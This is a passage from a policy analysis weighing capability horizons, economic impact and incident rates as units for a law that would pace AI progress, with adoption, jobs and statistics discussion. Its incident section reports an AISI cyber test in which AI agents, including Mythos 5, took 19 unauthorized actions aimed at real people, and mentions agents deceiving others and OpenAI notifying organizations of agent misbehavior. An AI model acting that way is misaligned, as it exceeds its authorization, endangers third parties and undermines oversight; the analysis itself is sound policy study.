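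A constant gap would do little harm to a pacing rule, because even if the test's horizons were always 33 times too long, a doubling in the test would still mean a doubling in real work. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If so, a limit on doublings in the test would restrict progress that mostly wasn't reaching real work. The record covers only five months at two companies, and more companies would have to publish such data before anyone could tell whether the gap is growing.

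#### Whether each doubling is an equal step

In the original test, the length of a task explained about 83 percent of the variation in the models' average success. But longer tasks also require more expertise. Almost anyone with some computer experience can recognize a type of file in three seconds, while the eight-hour task of speeding up financial software requires specialized knowledge of graphics chips. A model might succeed at longer tasks because it stays on course for longer or because it knows more, and the horizon doesn't show which. The difference matters to workers because a long routine job, such as checking a thousand invoices, may need little expertise, and METR would count it as many short tasks.

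*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tests the assumption of equal steps. It uses data from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how human time converts into difficulty for AI, without assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly rises with task length between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, or 3.3 doublings.

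The best models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the rapid growth in those years may have come more from the scale than from improvement in the models. The scale can't explain growth since then, because Fithian found that the relation is close to a straight line at longer lengths. That is fairly good news for a law proposed today, but the tests contain too few long tasks to show whether the line stays straight at weeks and months.

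#### Whether employers hand over the work

At a model's 50 percent horizon, half its attempts fail, but the failures are partly predictable. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were which could give GPT-5 the third it always completed and leave the others to people.

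The value of a model that succeeds only half the time depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes a person five hours, and a person has to redo every failure. If checking takes one hour, the task requires an average of 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 hours of human work, a saving of 30 percent. If checking takes three hours, the average is 5.5 hours, which is longer than doing the task without the model. Programmers can often check code by running it, while a lawyer may have to read every case that a brief cites. A model with the same time horizon in both fields could therefore change programming years before it changes law.

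Most jobs also consist of many tasks, and a model may be good at some and bad at others of the same length. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex programming tasks involving inference. A researcher who does both kinds of work still has a job, but the job changes. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models Epoch AI tested on its own work in November met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index. Whether employers hire fewer people depends on how they rearrange the tasks left for people, which a time horizon can't show.

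### Five hours in the test, 42 minutes in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the best early evidence of how much work people actually hand over to AI. Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs for its users. A turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. At the time, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly five hours.

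Anthropic warns against comparing the two figures directly. METR's five hours measure how long a person would need, while the 42 minutes measure how long Claude ran in its longest turns. If Claude worked seven times as fast as a person, those turns would contain about five hours of human work. The settings also differ. In METR's test, nobody interrupts the model and its mistakes have no consequences. In practice, Claude stops to ask which of several approaches the user prefers, and users interrupt to correct it or because it is taking too long.

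Even so, Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", in which models can handle more independence than people give them. Its evidence is that the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, without jumping when a new model came out. Anthropic suggests that experienced users were learning to trust the tool and trying more ambitious projects, while the product also improved. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent.

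The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, although the models had not become weaker. The number of users doubled by mid-February, and Anthropic thinks turns may have shortened because of the new users and because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. Over a few months, the amount of independent work in Claude Code rose and fell for reasons that had little to do with the time horizon. A pacing rule that froze the horizon for three years would not remove those reasons, and users could keep giving longer tasks to the models they already had.

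## Deployed economic impact

Claude Code's users delegated more work to it in the winter of 2025, even without a better model. A legislature that wants to protect workers could therefore limit the use of AI, or the effects of that use, rather than the models' abilities. It would first have to decide what to measure, because "economic impact" can refer to at least five different quantities.

| Quantity | US figure | Who notices it |
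|---|---|---|
| Adoption | About 18% of firms at the end of 2025 | Employers, and courts when a tool harms someone |
| Spending on AI | About $840 billion a year on data centers and their equipment | Investors, the Federal Reserve, voters near data centers |
| Share of work done with AI | Between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours in 2024 | Employers, professions, schools |
| Productivity | Labor productivity up about 2.5% in a year, mostly for other reasons | Central banks, budget offices |
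| Employment and wages | 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the old trend predicts, cause disputed | Workers, unemployment offices, voters, legislatures |

Adoption, spending and hours of use can all rise without anyone losing a job or becoming richer. Economic effects also take different amounts of time to appear. A court may hear about a faulty hiring tool soon after one employer adopts it, but a central bank may wait years to see a clear change in productivity.

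### Tests of paid work

Two benchmarks are easy to mistake for economic measures because they test models on the kind of work people are paid to do. OpenAI's *GDPval*, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals turned their own work into tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Others in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of the comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 and, in March 2026, 83 percent for GPT-5.4.

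Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, set a harder test with 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, data analysis and video animation. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and human reviewers decide whether its work is as good as a paying client would expect. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The best rate was 2.5 percent when the test came out in October 2025. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports July 2026 rates of 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. The previous record was 4.17 percent.

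In the spring of 2026, the best models matched or beat professionals in more than 80% of GDPval's comparisons but completed only about 4% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. GDPval tasks include everything the model needs in the prompt and mostly call for a document. A freelance project may require a working game or a 3D model, and the median one takes a person 11.5 hours. Length alone doesn't explain the difference. 凤凰网科技 reports that tasks that take people longer are not reliably harder for AI on the Remote Labor Index, although they are in programming.

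Some of July's improvement came from how the Center for AI Safety ran the test. A second AI played a demanding client and sent poor work back for correction, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models. At that limit, a client who let Fable 5 attempt every project would pay about $950 in computing costs for each acceptable result, although the average project is worth about $600. But if the cost of a given level of performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye found, the same result would cost about $73 a year later, so using AI for these projects could become cheap even under a rule that froze the models' abilities.

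Both tests measure what an employer could get from AI, which is a capability. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why such scores rise faster than economic impact. For example, test makers choose tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train their models for the test. In Epoch AI's October trial on its own office work, the top models earned 65 percent of the available marks.

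### Surveys, GDP and productivity

The 18 percent adoption figure comes from a Census Bureau survey of businesses, reported in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026). In a survey of individuals, Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* found that 45 percent of adults under 65 used generative AI in August 2024, and that the share had continued to rise by May 2026. Both figures can be right, because the survey of individuals counts personal use, such as asking a chatbot about a recipe, and the business survey counts a corner shop as much as a company with 100,000 employees.

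As Gowder notes in a summary for the innovation policy group SSTI, the Census Bureau changed its question about AI use in late 2025. It used to ask whether a business used AI to produce goods or services, and it now asks about use in any business function. More firms can truthfully answer yes to the new question, so a change of wording could push the adoption rate over a legal limit.

Adoption is also a poor measure of how much a firm uses AI. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed US executives and found adoption "widespread but shallow". The executives believed AI had raised productivity by more than their own figures showed. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, likewise concludes that most firms use AI very little or not at all.

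Spending on AI is easier to see. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the data center boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. Furman assumed that the United States imports 75 percent of this, and imports do not add to GDP, so the direct gain is about 0.3 percent. The boom in AI stocks also makes households richer and more willing to spend. Furman estimates that the two effects together have raised GDP by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. He stresses that this model is one of several possible approaches and that the true import share could be higher.

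These are effects of building AI, and Furman's estimates leave out any gains from using it. Building AI also lowers unemployment, whereas workers fear that AI will raise it. In a labor force of about 170 million, 0.3 percentage points is roughly half a million people, so the boom could be hiding job losses of that size elsewhere. If investors lost confidence, construction jobs would disappear and the hidden losses would show up at the same time, even if no model had improved.

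The gains from using AI should eventually appear in productivity data, but Furman calls the signs so far "debatable and not large". CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent in the year to March 2026. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labor and equipment can't explain, was only 0.07 percent after the San Francisco Fed corrected for how intensively companies used both. The second figure slightly understates any gains from AI, because buying computers for workers raises only the first. But Carollo and colleagues trace most of the recent pickup in productivity to causes older than generative AI.

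### The missing jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, estimated that there were about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that companies are mostly hiring fewer people rather than laying people off.

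The size of the shortfall depends on the trend line. If white-collar jobs would have grown about two thirds of a percentage point more slowly each year after 2019 than the trend line assumes, for reasons unrelated to AI, there would be no shortfall. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree as possible reasons. The decline began only a month after GPT-4's release, when few companies could have reorganized their work around AI, so something else probably started it, though AI may have prolonged it.

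Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among RAISE US's partners. Their involvement could bias the result in either direction, since AI companies want their products to look powerful but don't want to be blamed for lost jobs.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the best payroll study, compares workers within the same company instead of relying on a trend line. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used monthly records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI can do, then compared employment in the most and least exposed occupations at each firm. This removes the effect of cuts to every kind of job, which a company may make when it is short of money. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed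 occupations, such as software development and customer service, still fell 13 percent relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar decline. The losses were concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help them do the tasks.

Comparing workers within the same company can't account for a shock that hits one occupation at every company. If high interest rates made every company postpone software projects, employment of young programmers would fall for a reason unrelated to AI. The economists found similar results when they left out technology companies, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. ADP's customers are also not a random sample of employers, and the decline starts in late 2022, which seems early for AI to be the cause.

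Other studies disagree about whether AI has hurt employment or pay, and for whom. Anthropic's economists found that the effect on unemployment in exposed occupations was indistinguishable from zero, but they found "suggestive evidence" of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25, according to Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026). The Stanford study found that employment had changed more than pay. By contrast, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, found that real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent in exposed occupations, with no detectable effect on employment. It found the largest effect on low-paid service workers and none on top earners, which is odd because AI's heaviest users include programmers. A review for Brookings calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature.

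A few more years of data may let researchers settle how many jobs are lost to AI, but a regulator enforcing a limit of, say, 300,000 such losses per year would need an answer within months. On current evidence, one side could argue that companies had exceeded the limit several times over, and the other that they had never come near it.

### How fast a new technology should spread

Even with perfect data, a legislature would have to choose a speed. Economists have modeled that choice, and two of their models support going slower than companies would on their own, for different reasons.

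Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a technology that might be dangerous in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). The new technology is more productive than the old one and improves faster, but society doesn't know whether people will misuse it disastrously. If a disaster comes, it does damage in every sector that uses the technology, and some sectors can't switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe. Suppose the initial probability that it is dangerous is μ₀, and that a dangerous technology causes a disaster at an average rate of λ a year. After t years without one, the probability is:

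μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (1 − μ₀ + μ₀e^(−λt))

If μ₀ is 20 percent and λ is 0.5, both invented values, the probability of damage falls to about 5 percent in three years. In a simplified version of the decision, a sector should adopt the technology once the expected damage is smaller than the gain. A sector that could lose three times what it would gain can therefore start at once, while one that could lose ten times what it would gain should wait about 19 months, until the probability is below 10 percent.

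In the model, the best path is gradual adoption that usually speeds up as confidence grows. Companies left to themselves adopt the technology too fast because they don't bear all the damage. A single tax or rule for every sector helps but generally can't produce the best path, because sectors differ in how much they have to lose. Most surprisingly, if a technology's potential damage is large and grows with its productivity, society should adopt it more slowly the faster it improves, because a disaster would destroy more.

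People learn much of what they know about AI accidents by using the models, so a ban on deployment would also stop much of the learning that was supposed to justify lifting it. The argument for waiting is strongest if the danger would become clear over time without deployment. People might learn more from a small trial in each sector than from a delay.

Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi's argument in *Inefficient Automation* (2025) doesn't depend on a disaster. It assumes that displaced workers take a long time to move into new occupations and can't borrow much in the meantime. Automation typically costs money and disrupts work now, and brings gains later. A company weighs those costs and gains using the market interest rate. Displaced workers who have run out of savings need income now and place much less value on later gains, even if they would eventually share in them.

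Suppose automating a process reduces the income available this year by $100 and raises it by $110 next year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, next year's gain is worth about $105 today, so the company goes ahead. A worker who can't borrow might need $120 next year to make up for losing $100 now, and would value the gain at only about $92 today. The company doesn't account for this lower value when it decides.

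Beraja and Zorzi assume that the government can tax automation but can't compensate displaced workers perfectly. They find that it should then slow automation while workers are moving to new jobs. With perfect compensation, it could leave automation alone. Slowing automation raises efficiency even if the government doesn't care about inequality, and it remains worthwhile alongside generous social insurance. The reason to intervene disappears once the workers have moved.

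This result suits a pacing rule because it justifies a lower speed rather than a permanent ban. The result depends on the delay between the costs and the gains. If an employer can switch to an AI tool in a week and benefit immediately, the company's view and the worker's are closer together, although the worker still has to find another job. Both models also take the invention as given, so they help a legislature decide how quickly hospitals or law firms should adopt AI, but not how quickly AI companies should improve it.

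### Whether adoption already limits the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society already mostly controls how fast AI affects the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products from them and adopting those products. A model can improve quickly, but before using it a hospital has to test it, train staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and change how people work together. Factories needed decades to benefit from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulation is strict.

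They answer the usual evidence of rapid adoption by looking at how intensively people use AI. In 2024, about 40 percent of American adults reported using generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. Later surveys of firms show much the same pattern. If their argument is right, employers, professions and regulators already set the pace of the change that workers and courts have to absorb. Limiting the models would then add little protection, and a government could do more good by helping institutions adapt.

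The main reply is that an AI company doesn't have to wait for any of these institutions before using its own models. It can give a new model to its researchers on the day training ends, and they can check much of the model's work by running the code. Amodei writes that AI models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, though four years earlier they could barely write a coherent line. Amodei runs one of these companies, but his account is consistent with METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before. Kinniment and colleagues also report rapid improvement in the abilities that matter most for AI research.

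Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that hospitals and law firms still have to adopt a better model before it changes anyone's job. But slow adoption doesn't slow research, so the gap between what models can do and what employers ask of them may grow, much like the overhang that builds when loss is held fixed. The gap could close quickly if a later model could do the slow work of adoption itself, such as connecting old databases and training staff. Slow adoption by employers also gives no protection against harm that doesn't depend on them, such as the July attack on Hugging Face.

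The disagreement is therefore partly about which changes matter. The adoption data are a good reason to be fairly calm about the jobs of hairdressers and paralegals, but someone worried about automated AI research learns almost nothing from them.

### Limits on deployment

A rule in this unit could restrict how employers use AI. A legislature might phase AI into one occupation at a time, require a minimum number of human staff, tax employers that replace workers, or cap the share of jobs a company may automate each year. The duty would have to fall mainly on employers, because the number of jobs a new model will replace depends on the decisions of thousands of customers, and the AI company can't know it in advance.

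A limit on layoffs could use records that employers already keep. But if the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US are right, most of the missing workers were never hired, so the limit would not count them. A company could comply by letting people retire and hiring no one, which would place the whole burden on the young. A new company that relied on AI from the start would have nobody to lay off, and could take customers from older firms that obeyed the rule. An employer could also buy the work from a supplier abroad. A limit on jobs automated would cover more of these cases, but someone would have to decide whether AI had replaced a job that never existed.

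Such a rule could also speed up research. Dean and Larsen want AI companies to move compute from research to customers. A limit on deployment encourages the opposite, because a company that isn't allowed to sell as much AI has spare chips for experiments. But the company would also have less revenue. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on data centers and related equipment from 2025 to 2032. Investors will fund that only if they expect customers, so a strict limit could eventually slow research by cutting off funding, though the spare chips might matter more in the first year or two.

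### Unemployment as a trigger

A government could instead wait for visible harm and then act automatically. The *Economic Policy Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes something like this. Its main trigger is the unemployment rate, which Anthropic chose because people understand it and statisticians measure it regularly.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for citizens, training grants, wage insurance, tax credits for companies that retain workers |
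| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for hard-hit sectors, rules and incentives that manage the pace of displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, paid for by new taxes |

Only the 10 percent level includes anything like a pacing rule. Anthropic would then support regulations that control how fast firms displace workers, provided they applied to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others. These regulations would slow job losses without limiting the models. In an accompanying essay, Amodei proposes letting the government block the deployment of a model for four kinds of risk, which do not include job losses: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse.

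A trigger has the advantage of letting a legislature write and pass a law before it is needed. If a law takes three years to write and Congress starts when unemployment reaches 10 percent, workers wait three years for help that could have started within weeks had the law already been in place. The United States has had such a trigger for unemployment benefits since 1970. Anthropic notes that it can activate late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions.

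An unemployment trigger would also respond to job losses that AI didn't cause. In April 2020, the pandemic raised unemployment to 14.8 percent, and a rule of this kind would have slowed the use of AI. The trigger can also miss harm from AI, because a graduate who wanted an office job but works in a café doesn't count as unemployed, and neither does one who stays at university because nobody is hiring. Even if AI had caused all 1.5 million missing jobs and every one of those workers were unemployed, they would add less than one percentage point to the unemployment rate. Anthropic wants governments to watch wages, underemployment and the share of people in the labor force as well. This would catch more of the harm, but it would again be hard to tell how much of it AI caused, since all of these measures change for many reasons.

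The recent past shows how late the trigger would come. US unemployment was 3.5 percent when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. By June 2026, when a three-year law passed at that time would have just expired, the latest figure was 4.3 percent, according to Fortune (2026). A legislature that tracked only this number would have seen a rise of 0.8 points, too little to reach even Anthropic's lowest level. Over roughly the same period, METR's time horizon for the best model rose more than 270-fold, from 3.5 minutes to at least 16 hours.

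A sharp rise in unemployment would not give much more warning. In the last deep recession before the pandemic, the rate rose from 5 to 10 percent in 22 months, between December 2007 and October 2009. If AI caused a rise at that speed and the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would double six more times while unemployment rose from Anthropic's lowest level to the level at which Anthropic mentions the pace of displacement. Anthropic concedes that AI may advance fast enough to make some of its proposals inadequate before anyone can implement them.

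Part of this delay is acceptable to someone who cares only about labor markets. Labor markets have to adjust to changes in unemployment, wages and hiring, so a rule based on these measures needs no uncertain conversion from operations or index points into jobs. If models improve 270-fold and few people lose work, workers have had little to adjust to, and a rule that didn't slow progress would have been right.

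A cap on deployed economic impact would fail badly as a limit on automated AI research, because so few people do that research. Suppose the leading companies replaced 10,000 of their researchers and engineers with AI, and none of them found another job. The US unemployment rate would rise by 0.006 percentage points, too little to show in the official figure, which is rounded to the nearest tenth of a point.

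## Rates of incidents and harm

The July attack on Hugging Face had no visible effect on employment, but within four months prosecutors and nonprofit groups were citing it in lawsuits. Parrack traces the September calls for pacing to a series of such incidents. A legislature could therefore use harmful events as the unit for its limit, for example by requiring companies to slow down if AI causes more than a set number of serious incidents in a year.

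### Incidents, near misses and rates

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident as an event that caused harm or could have, and calls the second kind a near miss. It notes that experts had not agreed on a definition by July 2025. The OECD uses "incident" only for actual harm and "hazard" for potential harm. The EU's AI Act has a narrower category, the "serious incident", which leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

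Even a simple case can be hard to classify. In Taiwan, bank staff and police recently stopped an 81-year-old man from sending money to a scammer who had used AI-generated photos. Since he lost nothing, this was a near miss, which would be a hazard under the OECD's definitions. But the software behind the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* labeled it an incident.

A count is the number of incidents in a period, and a rate is that number divided by the amount of use. The two can move differently, as these invented figures show.

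| | Year 1 | Year 2, same risk per use | Year 2, safer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 billion | 2 billion | 2 billion |
| Incidents per 100 million uses | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Incidents | 10 | 20 | 15 |

If use doubles while the risk per use stays constant, the number of incidents doubles but the rate does not change. In the last column, the models are 25 percent safer, but a limit of 10 incidents a year would still penalize the companies. A rate is therefore the fairer measure of a model's safety. However, courts and hospitals have to deal with every case, so the count better reflects the burden on institutions.

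Someone also has to define a "use". A one-line answer from a chatbot and a 42-minute job by an agent could each count as one use, although the agent has far more opportunity to do damage. If the law counted uses this way, a company could lower its rate by giving away millions of trivial answers.

### Two databases

The AI Incident Database relies on human editors to review submissions about events in the news and other public sources. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55 percent in the last year. Incidents per use would have fallen by 22 percent if the use of AI doubled in that year, but risen by 24 percent if use grew by a quarter.

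In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, actual or narrowly avoided harm, and adequate evidence. The system had a causal role if the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without it. Editors normally leave out errors that stay inside a test and have no consequences. They record a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A worker cutting the power to a dangerous robot counts, but a robot detecting its own fault and shutting down usually doesn't. Editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

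The OECD's monitor searches the world's news automatically. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that software groups articles into events, and language models then classify each event as an incident, a hazard or neither. Stanford HAI reports a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month. That average would amount to about 3,900 incidents a year, nearly 11 times the AI Incident Database's figure for 2025. Some may be duplicates, because the software is likely to treat an article that appears more than four days after an event as a separate event.

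Hazards are an even less suitable basis for a limit. On September 12, the OECD monitor recorded two hazards that consisted of AI company leaders calling for slower development. If a limit covered both incidents and hazards, such calls would count toward it.

#### What the press notices

Both databases depend largely on what journalists and editors choose to look at. Suppose AI causes 20,000 harmful events every year, and the press covers 1 percent of them in one year and 1.5 percent in the next. The recorded count rises from 200 to 300 although nothing has become more dangerous. The count can also fall although nothing has become safer, because journalists stop reporting incidents that have become common, such as fake celebrity videos.

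Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 records from May through July 2026, compared with 108 reported for November through January. One of the new records concerns a wrongful arrest in 2021, and at least 15 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had seen reports of fake election videos in Kosovo and then searched the local press, working backward in time. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as evidence of how often harm occurs.

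OECD researchers try to correct for press attention by dividing the number of incidents by the number of AI-related news events. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a conference presentation, found that the count of incidents was rising but this ratio was stable. The correction helps, but the amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much AI is used. A popular product launch, for example, generates stories that lower the ratio without making anyone safer.

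Surveys collect incident data directly from organizations instead of relying on press reports. In a survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, the share of organizations reporting AI incidents was 8 percent in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organizations, however, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent.

### Duties to report

Laws can require companies to report incidents that journalists would never hear about. Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for incidents involving high-risk systems, depending on severity, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025). Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). California's deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours for the most urgent risks (Fisher Phillips, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark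 AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*).

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if urgent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

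These reports may not give the public a count it can check. According to CalMatters (2025), Californians can't obtain the contents of companies' reports through public records requests. State legislators and the governor can see them, though trade secrets may be removed. The state will publish its own annual summary starting in 2027.

A company that reports an incident risks bad publicity and lawsuits. The European Commission has tried to reassure companies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But if a pacing rule were based on rates of incidents and harm, each report would also bring the company closer to a forced slowdown, even if it had done nothing wrong.

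Companies also decide how hard to look for incidents. After a serious incident in one of its tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, searched about 40,000 old test records for similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A company near its legal limit would have good reason not to run such a search.

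### How many incidents was that?

The incident that prompted AISI's search took place in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test that AISI ran 122 times on seven models. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their makers' safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorized actions by AI agents in 10 of the runs, aimed at real people and organizations. AISI found no resulting harm, partly because one of the people involved was careful.

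| Way of counting | Result |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized actions | 19 |
| Runs with at least one unauthorized action | 10 of 122, or 8% |
| AISI's own classification | 1 serious incident |
| AI Incident Database's rules | Probably 1 near miss |
| "Serious incident" in the EU AI Act | Probably 0, because nobody suffered harm |
| "Critical safety incident" in SB 53 | Probably 0 |

In most cases, an incident counts under SB 53 only if it involves a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its own developer, but these agents deceived other people.

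There are arguments for both a high and a low count of incidents. AISI notes that the 19 actions were not separate incidents, since most came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and that the test conditions did not resemble public use. But it found that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. A regulator that counted only harm would have recorded nothing, although AISI had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world.

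Parrack reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents. Those notifications could stem from a handful of incidents or from more than a hundred.

### When a rise is more than chance

Suppose everyone agrees on the definition, companies report everything, and a regulator expects 10 serious incidents a year. The actual number will vary by chance even if the risk stays the same. If incidents are independent and λ is the expected number, the probability of exactly k incidents follows the Poisson formula:

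P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

The probability of 16 or more incidents is about 5 percent when λ is 10 and 84 percent when λ is 20. An alarm set at 16 would therefore go off about one year in 20 if the risk had not changed, and would detect a true doubling of the risk about five times in six. But the regulator has to wait a full year for the count, and at the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows tenfold in that year.

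A shorter wait makes the alarm weaker, while more incidents make it stronger.

| Expected incidents in the period | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one a year, counted for a year) | 4 | 2% | 14% |
| 3.3 (ten a year, counted for four months) | 7 | 5% | 50% |
| 10 (ten a year, counted for a year) | 16 | 5% | 84% |
| 25 (100 a year, counted for three months) | 34 | 5% | 99% |

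If the regulator also counted minor incidents and near misses, as suggested in the table, it would notice a change within months because these events are more frequent. But it would rely more heavily on the events that are hardest to define and easiest to hide.

The alarm works less well outside these ideal conditions, even with 10 incidents a year. If use doubles while the risk per use stays constant, the expected number of incidents is also 20, so the alarm has the same 84 percent chance of going off although the models are no more dangerous. The regulator would have to raise the threshold as use grows. If incidents come in pairs because each flaw causes two, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5 to 13 percent.

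Underreporting does more damage. Suppose companies reported every incident while the regulator was setting the threshold, but report only three quarters once the limit applies. The chance of detecting a doubling in the incident rate then falls from 84 to 43 percent. If they report only half, the reported rate stays the same even when the true rate doubles. This is a form of Goodhart's law, because limiting the reported rate makes the reports less reliable.

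### What no incidents can prove

A model that has never caused an incident may simply not have had enough opportunities. If the risk is p per trial, the chance of no incident in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one for which this chance is 5 percent. Solving for p gives a simple rule:

95 percent upper bound on p ≈ 3 / n

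In AISI's test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in 9 of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. If those five are equally risky, the 95 percent upper bound on their rate is 3/44, or about 7 percent of runs. The test therefore doesn't show that they are safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, whose rate was 3 percent.

If each year counts as one trial, there are far too few trials to measure the risk of a catastrophe. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. If no such event happens while a three-year law is in force, the exact upper bound on the risk is still 63 percent per year. To show from experience alone that the risk is below 1 percent a year, a regulator would need about 300 years without a catastrophe.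 Lifland and colleagues suggested a ceiling of 1 percent a month for existential catastrophe, which would take 25 years to confirm in this way. The models would also have to stay the same throughout, since one model's safe record is little evidence that its successor is safe.

Counting incidents also gives too little weight to rare, severe ones. If 99 incidents cost $1 million each and one costs $10 billion, that one makes up 1 percent of the count and 99 percent of the damage. A legislature could limit total damage instead, but the total would stay low and stable until a disaster, when it would be too late for the limit to prevent it.

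Counting near misses partly solves this problem. If one near miss in 1,000 led to a catastrophe, and 20 occurred each year, the risk would be about 2 percent a year. But nobody knows that fraction for AI, because no AI catastrophe of this size has happened.

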